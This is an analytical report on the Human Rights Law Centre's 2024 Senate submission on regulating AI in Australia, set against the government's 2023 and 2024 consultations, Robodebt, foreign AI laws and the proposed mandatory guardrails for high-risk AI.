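# The Human Rights Law Centre's submissions on Australia's proposals to regulate AI

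## The Human Rights Law Centre and Australia's AI consultations

The Human Rights Law Centre is an independent legal and advocacy organisation in Melbourne. In May 2024 it asked the federal Parliament to regulate artificial intelligence through law grounded in international human rights. A few months later the government consulted on binding rules for high-risk AI, meaning AI whose use could seriously harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or society at large. The government dropped the proposal in December 2025, when it published the *National AI Plan* (2025), and chose to rely on existing laws instead, as the Australian Human Rights Commission noted in its fact sheet *Technology* (2026). It now plans some binding duties for a much smaller group. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese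 promised legislation in November 2026 that would set safety and security standards for companies developing frontier AI (the most capable models), with a regulator to enforce them.

### The Centre

The Centre works through strategic legal action, policy proposals and advocacy, usually in coalition with community organisations, law firms, barristers and academics. Strategic legal action means choosing cases that might change the law as well as benefit the client. In one such case, the Centre acted for an asylum seeker who challenged Australia's role in offshore detention on Nauru. The High Court ruled against her in 2016.

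The Human Rights Law Centre's one known submission on AI law is Mejia-Canales (2024), *Inquiry on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*. David Mejia-Canales, a senior lawyer at the Centre, wrote the ten-page document, dated 10 May 2024, for a Senate inquiry.

The Centre, which has no statutory powers, is easy to confuse with the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission), a statutory body dating from 1986. The Commission handles discrimination complaints and advises the government. It made its own AI submissions in 2023 and 2024, separately from the Centre.

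### Human rights in Australian law

Australia is a party to seven major UN human rights treaties. Two are general covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. The other five cover racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture, children, and people with disabilities. Mejia-Canales lists all seven and concludes that Australia must guarantee the rights in them to everyone in its jurisdiction, online as well as offline.

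That is correct as a statement of international law, but it gives a claimant little help in an Australian court. The government can ratify a treaty, but only Parliament can make domestic law, so a treaty right becomes enforceable in Australia only once a statute gives effect to it. The High Court restated this rule in *Teoh*, a 1995 deportation case. Judges may still use a treaty to interpret an ambiguous statute. A person who has run out of remedies in Australia can also complain to a UN committee, though the committee's findings do not bind the government.

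Parliament has legislated parts of the treaties, chiefly those on discrimination, through the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, the Sex Discrimination Act 1984 and the Disability Discrimination Act 1992. A job applicant rejected by a screening program because of race or sex could therefore have a claim. Parliament has not legislated the covenant right to social security, so welfare recipients have only the entitlements that social security legislation gives them at the time. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Response to Safe and Responsible AI In Australia Discussion Paper* goes too far in claiming that Australia has "refrained from legislating human rights protections", since Australia has legislated some, though only some, of them.

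Many other countries fill such gaps with a general statute or charter of rights. The Australian proposal is a Human Rights Act, a national law listing rights that public authorities must respect. Australia is the only liberal democracy without one, as Brookes reported in *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk*, an article on the Commission's proposed model for such an Act. Under that model, public authorities would have to apply the same standards of procedural fairness to every decision, whether an official or a machine made it. Courts would have to interpret other legislation consistently with the Act where possible, and the Commission would gain power to conciliate human rights complaints.

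The Australian Capital Territory, Victoria and Queensland have their own human rights statutes. For example, section 38 of Victoria's 2006 Charter makes it unlawful for a Victorian public authority to act incompatibly with a human right, or to make a decision without properly considering the relevant rights. The Castan Centre at Monash University cited this section in a submission on AI. The Charter does not cover the federal agencies that run welfare, tax and immigration, or most private companies.

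The Centre wants a national Human Rights Act. It takes the sign-ups and donations for the campaign site Human Rights Act, which was still recruiting in November 2026. The campaign's supporters include trade unions, churches, Amnesty International and Oxfam. Parliament's human rights committee recommended such an Act in May 2024. The Centre sent its AI submission to the Senate that same month, but the submission does not ask for a Human Rights Act.

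If a country has a human rights act, its AI legislation can simply refer to it. Australia has no national act, so an Australian AI law would need to list the rights itself or refer directly to human rights treaties. In *Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Commission told the government that, without such an act, any test for "high-risk" would have to refer expressly to domestic human rights law and to Australia's international obligations.

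### Robodebt

Robodebt, a federal scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, is the best-known Australian case of harm from automated decisions. It ran from 2015 to 2019, and its main flaw was in its arithmetic.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and lived on benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax office held only her total for the year. The scheme spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the resulting $1,000 a fortnight with what she had reported. She therefore appeared to have $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing, and much of her benefit looked like an overpayment. The department that ran welfare payments then wrote to her, and she had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. If she did not reply, the department relied on the average.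 By law, her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, so a yearly average could not show that she owed anything.

Hundreds of thousands of people received debts in this way, and their remedies were slow. They could appeal to a tribunal, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, held in several cases that income averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, but it kept using the method on everyone else. Few people knew of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The first decisive court order came in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government conceded that her debt had no proper basis.

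A class action followed and ended in a settlement that Brookes puts at $1.8 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and $112 million was compensation. A royal commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

None of the court cases was based on human rights. Amato relied on administrative law, and the class action relied on the claim that the government had enriched itself unjustly. The Commission suggested in its model for a Human Rights Act that such an Act could have helped to stop the scheme, because officials would have had to consider people's rights before they began. That is plausible but hard to prove. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Officials might also have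 disregarded a duty to consider rights. The more valuable part of the idea seems to be a right that recipients could have enforced in court themselves in the first year.

Robodebt is also an awkward precedent for AI law because it used only data matching and division, not machine learning. A statute that applied only to systems that learn from data would not have covered it. The government is addressing automated decisions by its own agencies through a separate process. The advocacy page *Automated Decision-Making* explains that the royal commission called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and that the Attorney-General's Department became responsible for developing one. The department consulted between November 2024 and January 2025, and its *Published responses* page lists 36 responses.

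### The 2023 discussion paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) ran the main consultations on AI. On 1 June 2023 it opened a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, for public comment. The aim was to "identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape", a phrase the law firm Cornwalls quoted in *Mind the Gap*. The first deadline was 26 July, which the department extended to 4 August.

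The department asked 20 questions, including which risks existing law failed to cover, whether public bodies and private firms needed different rules, where transparency mattered most, and whether Australia should ban some uses of AI outright. It also left open how strict any new rules should be. Ministers sought views on voluntary tools and principles as well as on laws and mandatory standards, according to iTnews' *Federal govt opens submissions over safe use of AI*.

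Much of the paper dealt with a risk-based approach, in which duties grow stricter as the possible harm from a use of AI grows. The European Union's AI Act is the standard example. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on AI in areas like employment and law enforcement. Chatbots only have to be identified as machines, and spam filters face almost no requirements. The department sketched a simpler version with three levels of risk, ranging from minor and reversible harm to systemic or permanent harm. The accompanying duties included impact assessments, notices to the people affected, human involvement in decisions, explanations, staff training and monitoring. The department asked respondents whether they supported the approach, how it should treat general-purpose systems such as large language models, and whether it should be compulsory.

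Digital Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, supported a risk-based approach in principle but thought the proposed version too crude to be effective (Floreani 2023, *Submission*). It wanted outright bans on some technologies, including real-time facial recognition, and a federal human rights charter alongside any AI rules. Regulating by risk means accepting some harm in exchange for benefits, but some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no such exchange. A risk-based law can protect those rights by banning certain uses, though someone must first decide which uses to ban.

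The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses* page for this round. More than a fifth of the submissions came from individuals. The department also counted 345 people at online town halls and over 200 at roundtables. The Commission made a long submission, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023). No submission by the Centre is known, but it may have made one of the 62 that were not published.

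### What a submission can achieve

A submission is a written statement of views that anybody may send once a department or parliamentary committee has invited comment. Those who send one have no right to a reply, and a department can summarise what it received as briefly as it likes. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, which closed the 2023 round, grouped respondents into broad classes such as "community, digital rights and advocacy groups". It shows what the government took from the consultation as a whole, but it does not necessarily answer each organisation's argument.

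The Commission has greater standing, but the government had still not responded to its major 2021 report on human rights and technology when Brookes's article was published.

Parliamentary inquiries carry a somewhat stronger expectation of a government response. The Senate resolved in 1973 that governments should respond to its committees' reports within three months, and later governments accepted that timetable. No court will enforce it, and it applies to the committee's report, not to submissions to the inquiry. An advocate's best hope is therefore to persuade the committee, whose recommendations the government is supposed to answer.

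### The 2024 Senate inquiry

On 26 March 2024 the Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee with a single subject. In a media release from about the middle of that year, *Albanese Government should draw on human rights principles to mitigate risks*, the Human Rights Law Centre confirmed that it had made a submission to the committee and said it had asked for a risk-based approach grounded in international human rights law.

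The committee published an interim report in October 2024 and its final report that November. The government's response reached the House of Representatives on 1 April 2026, some sixteen months after the final report (Australian Government, 2026). By then the government had already abandoned its plan for binding rules on high-risk AI, so the response came too late to shape that decision.

### The 2024 proposals paper

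While the Senate committee was still at work, the department moved from open questions to a draft scheme. DataGuidance's *Australia* reports that on 5 September 2024 the department published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, which would place ten legal duties on those who develop or deploy high-risk AI. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), the department wanted views on how to define high-risk AI, what the guardrails should require, and which kind of legislation should make them binding.

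The second consultation closed on 4 October, after only a month. It drew over 300 submissions, and most respondents agreed to publication, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page. The Commission made a submission. Again, there is no known submission by the Centre, and it would be hard to prove that it didn't make one, because the department had technical problems during the consultation and asked anyone whose submission was missing from the page to get in touch.

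## What the Centre asked for

The Centre is not known to have written to the department in either consultation, so this account of its position on AI law relies on Mejia-Canales's Senate submission and the media release that followed. The submission ends by recommending only that Australia "carefully consider adopting a risk-based approach" to regulating AI, with international human rights law as its basis.

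### How specific the recommendation is

Parliament could satisfy this wording merely by holding a debate. The government was already considering risk-based rules when Mejia-Canales wrote. It had asked about them in the 2023 discussion paper, and in January 2024 it announced that it was looking at mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. By the time it dropped the guardrails in December 2025, it had considered the approach for two and a half years, so it had arguably done what the Centre recommended.

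The submission also lacks much of the detail needed to draft a bill. Mejia-Canales does not define high risk or say whether the duties should fall on the company that builds a system or the one that uses it. The submission names no regulator for AI and asks for no bans, compulsory impact assessments or right to sue, although several of these appear in the laws it describes as models. It does not expressly ask for a standalone AI Act covering the whole economy. Its praise for the EU's Act suggests support for one, but a government could also impose risk-based duties by amending privacy, consumer and discrimination law.

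The Human Rights Law Centre was firmer in its media release, where it called for laws to make AI and the companies behind it transparent and accountable. Mejia-Canales urged the government to follow "the world-leading examples set by Europe, Brazil and Canada", each of which was a general AI statute or a bill for one. The release is therefore better evidence than the submission that the Centre favoured an AI Act. But Senate committees work from submissions, and a committee member who read only the submission could have missed that preference.

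### The regulatory gap

Mejia-Canales begins the argument for the recommendation by predicting that private companies will exploit Australia's lack of a comprehensive AI framework grounded in human rights law. Companies seek profit, so they will probably favour lucrative uses of AI over socially useful ones. The public will find it hard to object because outsiders can rarely see how a system works or when it has failed.

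Some existing law already applies to AI, so "void" is too strong a word. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator found that Clearview AI, a US company that had collected billions of face images from the internet, had breached the Privacy Act. The regulator ordered the company to delete its images of people in Australia, but stopped pursuing the case in August 2024. This suggests that Australia's problem is partly a lack of rules and partly a lack of enforcement, and a new statute would not fix enforcement without a well-funded regulator.

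Risk-based regulation does not address the separate point about lucrative uses, because a law that stops a company from selling harmful products can't make it build useful ones that lose money. *AI governance and human rights* (Jones 2023), written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, suggests funding AI research outside the commercial sector to develop such products. Mejia-Canales relies on the paper for most of the submission's reasoning but leaves this suggestion out.

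Mejia-Canales also mentions recent cases of malfunction and unfair decisions without naming any. Robodebt would have been the obvious example, and would probably have persuaded a senator more than a general warning. The Centre knew the scheme well. In its earlier statement *Computer-controlled penalties and robo-debt come with a devastating human impact*, its lawyer Monique Hurley warned that automated welfare decisions could deepen existing inequality. The Centre had also written to a UN special rapporteur about the subject.

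### Ethics and human rights

Many companies and governments have responded to worries about AI with codes of ethics. By 2022 one inventory listed more than 165 sets of guidelines. Mejia-Canales, following Jones, sees two defects in them. The first is that ethics is a branch of philosophy with no agreed set of norms, so two organisations may both promise "fairness" and mean different things by it. Jones quotes Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty: "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours." The second is that nobody can take a company to court for breaking its own code.

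On this view, human rights law provides the agreed standards that ethics lacks, because governments have already negotiated the treaties, and courts and UN committees have spent decades interpreting them. Jones points out that agreeing on the treaties took years of canvassing and compromise after the Second World War, and sees no reason to expect a new agreement on AI ethics to be easier.

The philosopher Cansu Canca had objected to this line of thought several years earlier, arguing in *AI & Global Governance* (2019) that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cannot replace ethics. An act can be wrong without violating anybody's human rights; as Downes summarised the argument, people have no right to be told the truth. A chatbot that flatters its users, for example, may do them a disservice that no treaty covers. The objection does little to weaken the Centre's position, because Mejia-Canales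 wants both ethics and human rights law and says that neither can substitute for the other. Jones likewise concedes that human rights are necessary for governing AI but not sufficient.

Enforcement is a bigger problem for the Centre. Jones can point to a French tribunal that ruled against facial recognition at the entrances to high schools, but French courts can apply the European Convention on Human Rights directly. Australian courts cannot apply a treaty that Parliament has not written into law. Until Parliament acts, an Australian with a complaint about AI may find a treaty right about as hard to enforce as a company's code of ethics. The argument therefore supports either a Human Rights Act or an AI statute that includes the relevant rights. The submission would have been stronger if the Centre had asked for one of them.

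To show how often people overlook human rights, Mejia-Canales says that only about 15 percent of the sets of AI governance principles that mention human rights use them as a framework. The sentence comes from Jones, whose own footnote contradicts it. The footnote cites a 2020 review of 36 prominent sets of principles, of which 23 referred to international human rights and five used them as a framework. Five is 22 percent of the 23 sets that mention human rights, so the 15 percent figure is too low. It is about right as a share of all 36 sets, which is 14 percent.

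The mistake hardly affects the argument, since 22 percent is still a small share. The same review gives less support to the claim that such principles "frequently ignore human rights altogether", because almost two thirds of them mentioned human rights. The review was also four years old by the time of the Senate inquiry, and UNESCO had since adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that puts human rights first among its values.

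### What companies owe

Human rights treaties bind governments, but private companies develop most AI. Mejia-Canales tries to address this with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the Principles, governments must take reasonable steps to ensure that companies respect human rights. Companies should carry out due diligence, which means finding out what harm their work might do to people, acting on what they find, checking whether the action helped, and reporting on it publicly. This applies to companies of any size, wherever they operate. An American developer that sells credit-scoring software to an Australian bank should therefore consider how the software might harm the bank's customers.

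The Principles do not make any of this compulsory for companies, so a loan applicant could not sue the American developer for ignoring them. Mejia-Canales writes that companies have a "duty" to respect human rights, while Jones writes "responsibility". The UN deliberately uses "duty" for states, which have obligations under international law, and "responsibility" for companies. Mejia-Canales acknowledges that businesses do not have the obligations of states, so "duty" is probably a slip in wording, but it makes the current rules for companies sound stricter than they are.

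A parliament can turn the Principles into binding law. Australia did so in a small way with the Modern Slavery Act 2018, which requires companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report on the risk of slavery in their operations and supply chains. Parliament set no fines for failing to report. The EU went further in 2024 with a directive on due diligence by large companies. Jones had expected it to be transformative, but the EU has since narrowed and delayed it. The obvious next step for the Centre was to propose compulsory due diligence for AI developers, with penalties. Mejia-Canales comes close to proposing this but only describes the Principles.

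### The four models

Most of the submission's detail describes four models: a law that was nearly finished, two foreign bills and an academic proposal.

Mejia-Canales gives the most space to the EU's AI Act and sets out its four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The high-risk level includes AI in education, public services, migration, employment and policing. Before selling such a system, a provider must assess its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and arrange for human oversight. The EU had reached political agreement on the text in December 2023 but had not formally adopted it when Mejia-Canales wrote.

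The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans began to apply in February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Someone in Paris whose job application is screened by a program today does not yet have the protections that the Centre wanted Australia to consider.

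Mejia-Canales pairs the Act with the EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and calls the two together a robust framework. This is an odd choice after an argument about the weakness of ethics, because the guidelines are voluntary, even though they draw on fundamental rights.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 follows the EU's approach. It would ban social scoring by public authorities and subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour, and it would allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about A$15 million) per infraction or 2 percent of a company's revenue. It would also give people rights, including the right to an explanation of an automated decision and the right to contest it. Mejia-Canales does not mention these rights, although they are the part of the bill closest to the Centre's concerns. Brazil's Senate passed an amended version in December 2024,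 but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger package on privacy, and the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The minister responsible for AI later ruled out bringing it back in the same form. The bill was also a poor model for the Centre. Mejia-Canales, like the Canadian government, describes it as holding high-impact systems to safety and human rights standards. But it exempted federal government institutions, so an Australian copy would not have applied to the department that ran Robodebt. It also left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

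The Australian model is a proposed law on facial recognition that the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney published in 2022. Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, co-wrote it. The law would require developers and users of facial recognition to assess each application's potential to harm human rights, and it would restrict or prohibit the most dangerous applications. It would also provide for a well-resourced regulator and for redress. No Australian parliament had enacted it by the end of 2025.

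Mejia-Canales proposes this model law as a template for regulating AI in general. It settles several questions that the recommendation leaves open, such as who must assess the risk and who checks the assessment. But facial recognition does only a few things, chiefly confirming who someone is, picking a person out of a crowd and guessing at traits such as age or mood, so a legislator can consider each one. AI as a whole has far too many uses for that, so a general law needs a definition of high risk that also works for uses nobody has thought of yet.

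### Whether later events weaken the case

The submission treats the Brazilian bill as a sign of international recognition that risk-based regulation matters. That part of the argument is weaker now, because only one of the three foreign models is known to have become law, and its central duties have not started. An Australian minister could fairly reply that the places the Centre cited as examples have slowed or stopped their work on regulating AI.

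Some evidence points the other way. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties but has not repealed them. South Korea, which the Centre did not cite, has a law that took effect in January 2026 and places additional duties on "high-impact" AI. The argument about ethics does not depend on foreign practice, since the lapse of a Canadian bill does not make companies' codes of ethics easier to enforce.

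The Centre's media release lists sexually abusive deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people, among the harms of AI. The EU's Act as it stood in 2024 mainly required deepfakes to carry a label, which does little for the person depicted. The EU has since added a ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect this month, according to the European Commission (December 2026) in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Australia's Parliament dealt with part of the problem much sooner, in August 2024, when it amended the criminal code to make sharing sexually abusive deepfakes without consent a federal crime. For a harm this easy to identify, a narrow amendment was faster than a general AI law. It is less clear that the same approach would work for biased decisions, because the victims often do not know they have been harmed.

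### Can rights guide engineers?

A common objection to the Centre's approach is that human rights are too general to help the people who build AI. A treaty guarantees equality without specifying what an engineer needs to know, such as which data to leave out and how many errors are too many. In *Clarifying human rights standards through artificial intelligence initiatives*, Lane supports a human rights approach to AI but finds that the law needs a good deal of clarification, above all for private businesses.

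People who rely on the same rights can disagree widely about facial recognition. Digital Rights Watch wanted an outright ban on its real-time use. Jones thinks human rights law permits the technology, if properly constrained, where there are good safety or security reasons for it. A government that promised to base its policy on human rights could choose either position.

Jones replies that human rights law includes a method for settling such conflicts. In cases about peaceful assembly, for instance, the UN Human Rights Committee asks whether the government interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, and whether it was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Other rights have similar tests.

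Hiring is a good example for applying the test because Australian discrimination law already contains a version of it. The Australian Human Rights Commission also treated hiring as a high-risk use of AI in its 2024 submission. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a large company, and a program shortlists 100 of the men and 50 of the women. The engineers find that it marks down anyone with an employment gap of more than a year, which affects more women because more of them have taken time off to raise children.

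Under the Sex Discrimination Act, a condition that disadvantages women is unlawful unless the employer proves it is reasonable. The factors to consider include how serious the disadvantage is, whether the employer could feasibly reduce it, and whether it is proportionate to the result the employer wants. Engineers can gather evidence on these questions by removing the employment gap from the program's data and running it again. If the program now shortlists 78 men and 72 women, and its picks do the job just as well, the employer will struggle to defend the original version. If the quality of the shortlist falls sharply, the employer has a better case, but should still look for a less harmful way to measure the same thing, such as a skills test.

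Once a statute has spelled out a general right to equality, engineers can therefore work out what to measure, which alternatives to try and who has to justify the result, but not how large a difference between men and women is acceptable. American regulators adopted a rule of thumb for this in 1978, using a threshold that could not have been derived from a treaty. Under the rule, a selection rate for one group below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The program in the example started at one half.

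The right to equality also does not settle which kind of equality the program should aim for. If the share of applicants who are qualified differs between men and women, a program that does better than chance cannot both shortlist the two groups at the same rate and make mistakes about them at the same rate, so someone has to choose between the two.

Turning rights into tests and thresholds is slow, which is part of the reason for the EU's delay. The technical standards meant to explain the high-risk duties to companies were not ready in time. Human rights law can still provide the aims and the method of weighing them, which is an advantage over a company's own code of ethics. But an Australian law on this model would need a regulator with enough technical staff to write the detailed rules, and the Centre's recommendation did not include one.

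## The 2024 guardrails proposal and the dispute over a standalone AI Act

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), has the same title as the 2023 discussion paper but is far more specific. A group of 12 AI experts led seven months of work on it, according to InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*. The department proposed ten duties for high-risk uses of AI and a test for deciding which uses are high-risk. It also set out three ways to make the duties law, without choosing between them.

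### Deciding what is high-risk

Companies and government agencies would apply the test themselves. They would consider the risk that an AI system might harm:

- an individual's human rights
- an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- an individual's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law.

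They would also consider how severe and widespread the harm could be.

The human rights principle covers rights in Australian law and in the treaties Australia has joined, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. It therefore includes rights that Parliament has not legislated. A system that wrongly cut everybody's benefits by the same amount could be high-risk even if it did not discriminate against anyone. The principle allows justified interference with rights, for example where a measure is necessary for public safety and its benefit to the public outweighs the harm to the individual.

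The department overstated how well Australian law already protects these rights. It wrote that the legal system includes "the disallowance of acts incompatible with" the seven main treaties. In fact, a 2011 statute only requires a statement on whether each new bill is compatible with them, and a parliamentary committee examines the bill. Parliament can still pass an incompatible law, and the courts must apply it. The 2011 statute does contain a list of rights, however, and the Human Technology Institute suggested using it in the definition of high-risk AI in its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024). Companies would then know which rights to consider, even without a Human Rights Act.

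The test is also partly circular. When judging how severe a risk is, a company could count the measures it had already taken to reduce that risk. An employer could argue that its hiring program was not high-risk because it had tested the program for bias, and so escape the legal duty to test it. Farthing and colleagues proposed letting companies ask an independent authority to review their assessments, which would help a company that was unsure but would not catch one that preferred not to ask. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) recommended an approach better suited to this problem, combining the principles with an open-ended list of high-risk uses, including hiring, promotion and dismissal.

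The department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

### The guardrails in a hiring case

Job screening is one of the department's examples. A program that decides whether applicants are suitable would be high-risk because it could deny people work and discriminate against certain groups, while a program that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be. It is unclear from the example whether a program would be high-risk if it only ranks applicants and a recruiter makes the decision. If the recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, the program has in effect rejected the other 950, so a good definition would have to include it.

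The program in the earlier example marked applicants down for employment gaps and so shortlisted half as many women as men. A software company built it and sold it to the employer. The department calls the software company a developer and the employer a deployer, and would give them different duties.

| Guardrail | Software company | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for compliance | Publish who oversees the program in use |
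| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, such as bias against people with employment gaps | Follow the instructions and watch for new risks in its own hiring |
| 3. Data | Check and record the quality and origin of the training data | Check any data it adds, such as its past hiring records |
| 4. Testing | Test the program before release and refine it afterwards | Monitor how it performs |
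| 5. Human oversight | Design the program so that people can understand it and step in | Train recruiters to judge its output |
| 6. Informing people | Make AI-generated content possible to label (hardly relevant here) | Tell applicants that it uses AI in decisions about them |
| 7. Challenges | No specific duty | Set up a way for applicants to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the program's abilities, limits and risks to the employer | Report failures and new risks to the software company |
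| 9. Records | Keep records of design, data and testing | Keep records of how it uses the program |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show before release that the program meets the guardrails | Possibly repeat the assessment if it retrains the program |

Testing would probably do the most to prevent harm, since the software company could correct the program before it rejected anyone. But the department let developers choose measures to suit a system's purpose, and fairness was only one option. A company that measured only how well successful applicants later did their jobs might never notice that the program treated men and women differently. The department also left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would carry out the conformity assessment. If the software company assessed itself, its certificate would give applicants little reassurance.

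A woman the program rejected would be somewhat better off than today, when she may never find out that a program screened her. The employer would have to tell her, give her enough information to contest the result, and make someone responsible for handling her complaint. The Commission wanted the law to also require this information to be understandable, because a technical description of the program would be useless to most applicants. Even with that change, the employer would still decide a complaint against itself.

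### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department's first option was to add the guardrails to existing laws one at a time. For hiring, those laws would include the discrimination statutes, the Fair Work Act and the Privacy Act. Employers would probably gain new duties, but the companies that make hiring software might not, because many existing laws apply to businesses that use AI and not to those that build it. The department thought this option could impose duties before an AI system's release only in fields whose laws already allow them, such as medical devices. Different regulators might also define high-risk AI differently.

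The second option was a framework law, a single statute that would define high-risk AI and set out all ten guardrails. The definition and guardrails would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. If Parliament amended the Sex Discrimination Act before the Age Discrimination Act, the guardrails might at first help people who complained of sex discrimination but not those who complained of age discrimination. Existing regulators would enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties, and the software company could still be out of reach.

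Under the third option, a standalone AI Act, the guardrails would bind the software company and the employer directly. A regulator could demand the test results before any applicant had complained. If another law already set an equal or higher standard, that law could take precedence. The department had followed Canada's bill more closely than the EU's Act, although the newspapers called this option an EU-style Act.

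None of the three options gave the rejected applicant a right to sue over a breach of a guardrail. The department left enforcement and liability until it had chosen an option. Farthing and colleagues had reservations about a new right to sue, because the guardrails mostly prescribe procedures, and a company could skip a step without harming anybody. They preferred a "piggy-back" clause, which would let a person who already has a legal claim use a breach of the guardrails to support it. The rejected woman could sue under the Sex Discrimination Act and point to the missing bias test. The law would also presume the employer liable for the decision unless the employer could show that somebody else, such as the software company, was responsible.

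The presumption would help her a good deal, since she could hardly find out which of the two companies had caused the problem. The piggy-back clause is less promising because it is modelled on section 39 of Victoria's Charter, and an independent review in 2015 recommended that Victoria let people bring human rights claims directly instead. Farthing and colleagues also suggested reducing the liability of companies that had complied in good faith, which might leave an applicant with less compensation even if the program had discriminated against her.

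### How close the proposal came to the Centre's position

Four months earlier, the Centre had asked the Senate to consider a risk-based approach grounded in international human rights law. The department's definition of high-risk AI fits that description well, but the guardrails do not expressly require anyone to comply with human rights. Rights would help determine whether a company had duties, but would not be part of those duties. To correct this, the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted the second guardrail amended to require companies to consider human rights when managing risks and to justify any limits on those rights.

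The lack of a new remedy is a more serious shortcoming. Unlike the codes of ethics that Mejia-Canales criticised, mandatory guardrails would give a regulator something to enforce, but an applicant would still depend on the employer's complaints process or on older laws. The Centre's recommendation had not mentioned remedies either, although its reasoning supported them. In other respects the department went further than the Centre by specifying who would have which duty and what kind of law could impose it.

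The proposal probably would not have covered Robodebt, because the department defined an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and Robodebt applied a fixed formula. This was a large gap for the Centre, given its interest in welfare, though the exclusion would have been sensible if the separate reform of automated government decisions had gone ahead quickly.

The Centre probably did not influence the proposal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not cite the Centre, though it cited the Commission's 2023 submission several times. It also cited two submissions to the Senate inquiry, from the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Electoral Commission, both dated 10 May 2024, the same day as the Centre's.

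### Agreement on guardrails, disagreement on an Act

In *Time-Consuming and Costly*, Swan (2024) reported in *The Sydney Morning Herald* that the government had received 300 submissions by mid-October and was about to publish 256. It had published 275 by 17 October, according to the lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) in *Taking responsibility*. The industry minister, Ed Husic, saw overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI but division over how to do it.

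People who write submissions are not a representative sample of the public, but support extended to businesses that the guardrails would bind. The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*, written when the proposals came out, welcomed the proposals and the risk-based approach. ANZ, in *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), supported the department's aim of maximising the benefits of AI while minimising harm.

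The Commission wanted an AI Act because it would apply consistently across the economy. It also wanted an independent AI Commissioner to enforce the rules, educate businesses and the public, and help existing regulators build expertise. The department had asked whether Australia should ban any uses of AI but had not proposed bans itself. The Commission proposed banning social scoring and sexual deepfakes, and called for a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with serious effects on people until there was a specific law. It conceded that an Act would take time, and urged the government not to delay narrower reforms while drafting one.

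The media union, the MEAA, told the department that developers were using AI to steal the work of artists and journalists, and that only an economy-wide Act would give workers and consumers enough protection. The guardrails would have helped its members in one respect, by requiring developers to disclose the sources of their training data. Copyright law would still have determined whether developers owed the artists any money.

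Support for an Act went beyond rights groups and unions. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended one. So did the *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) from Per Capita, a think tank that also wanted an AI Commissioner. The communications consumer group ACCAN, in *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), wanted the Act to set a minimum standard, with a well-resourced regulator and extra rules for particular fields where necessary.

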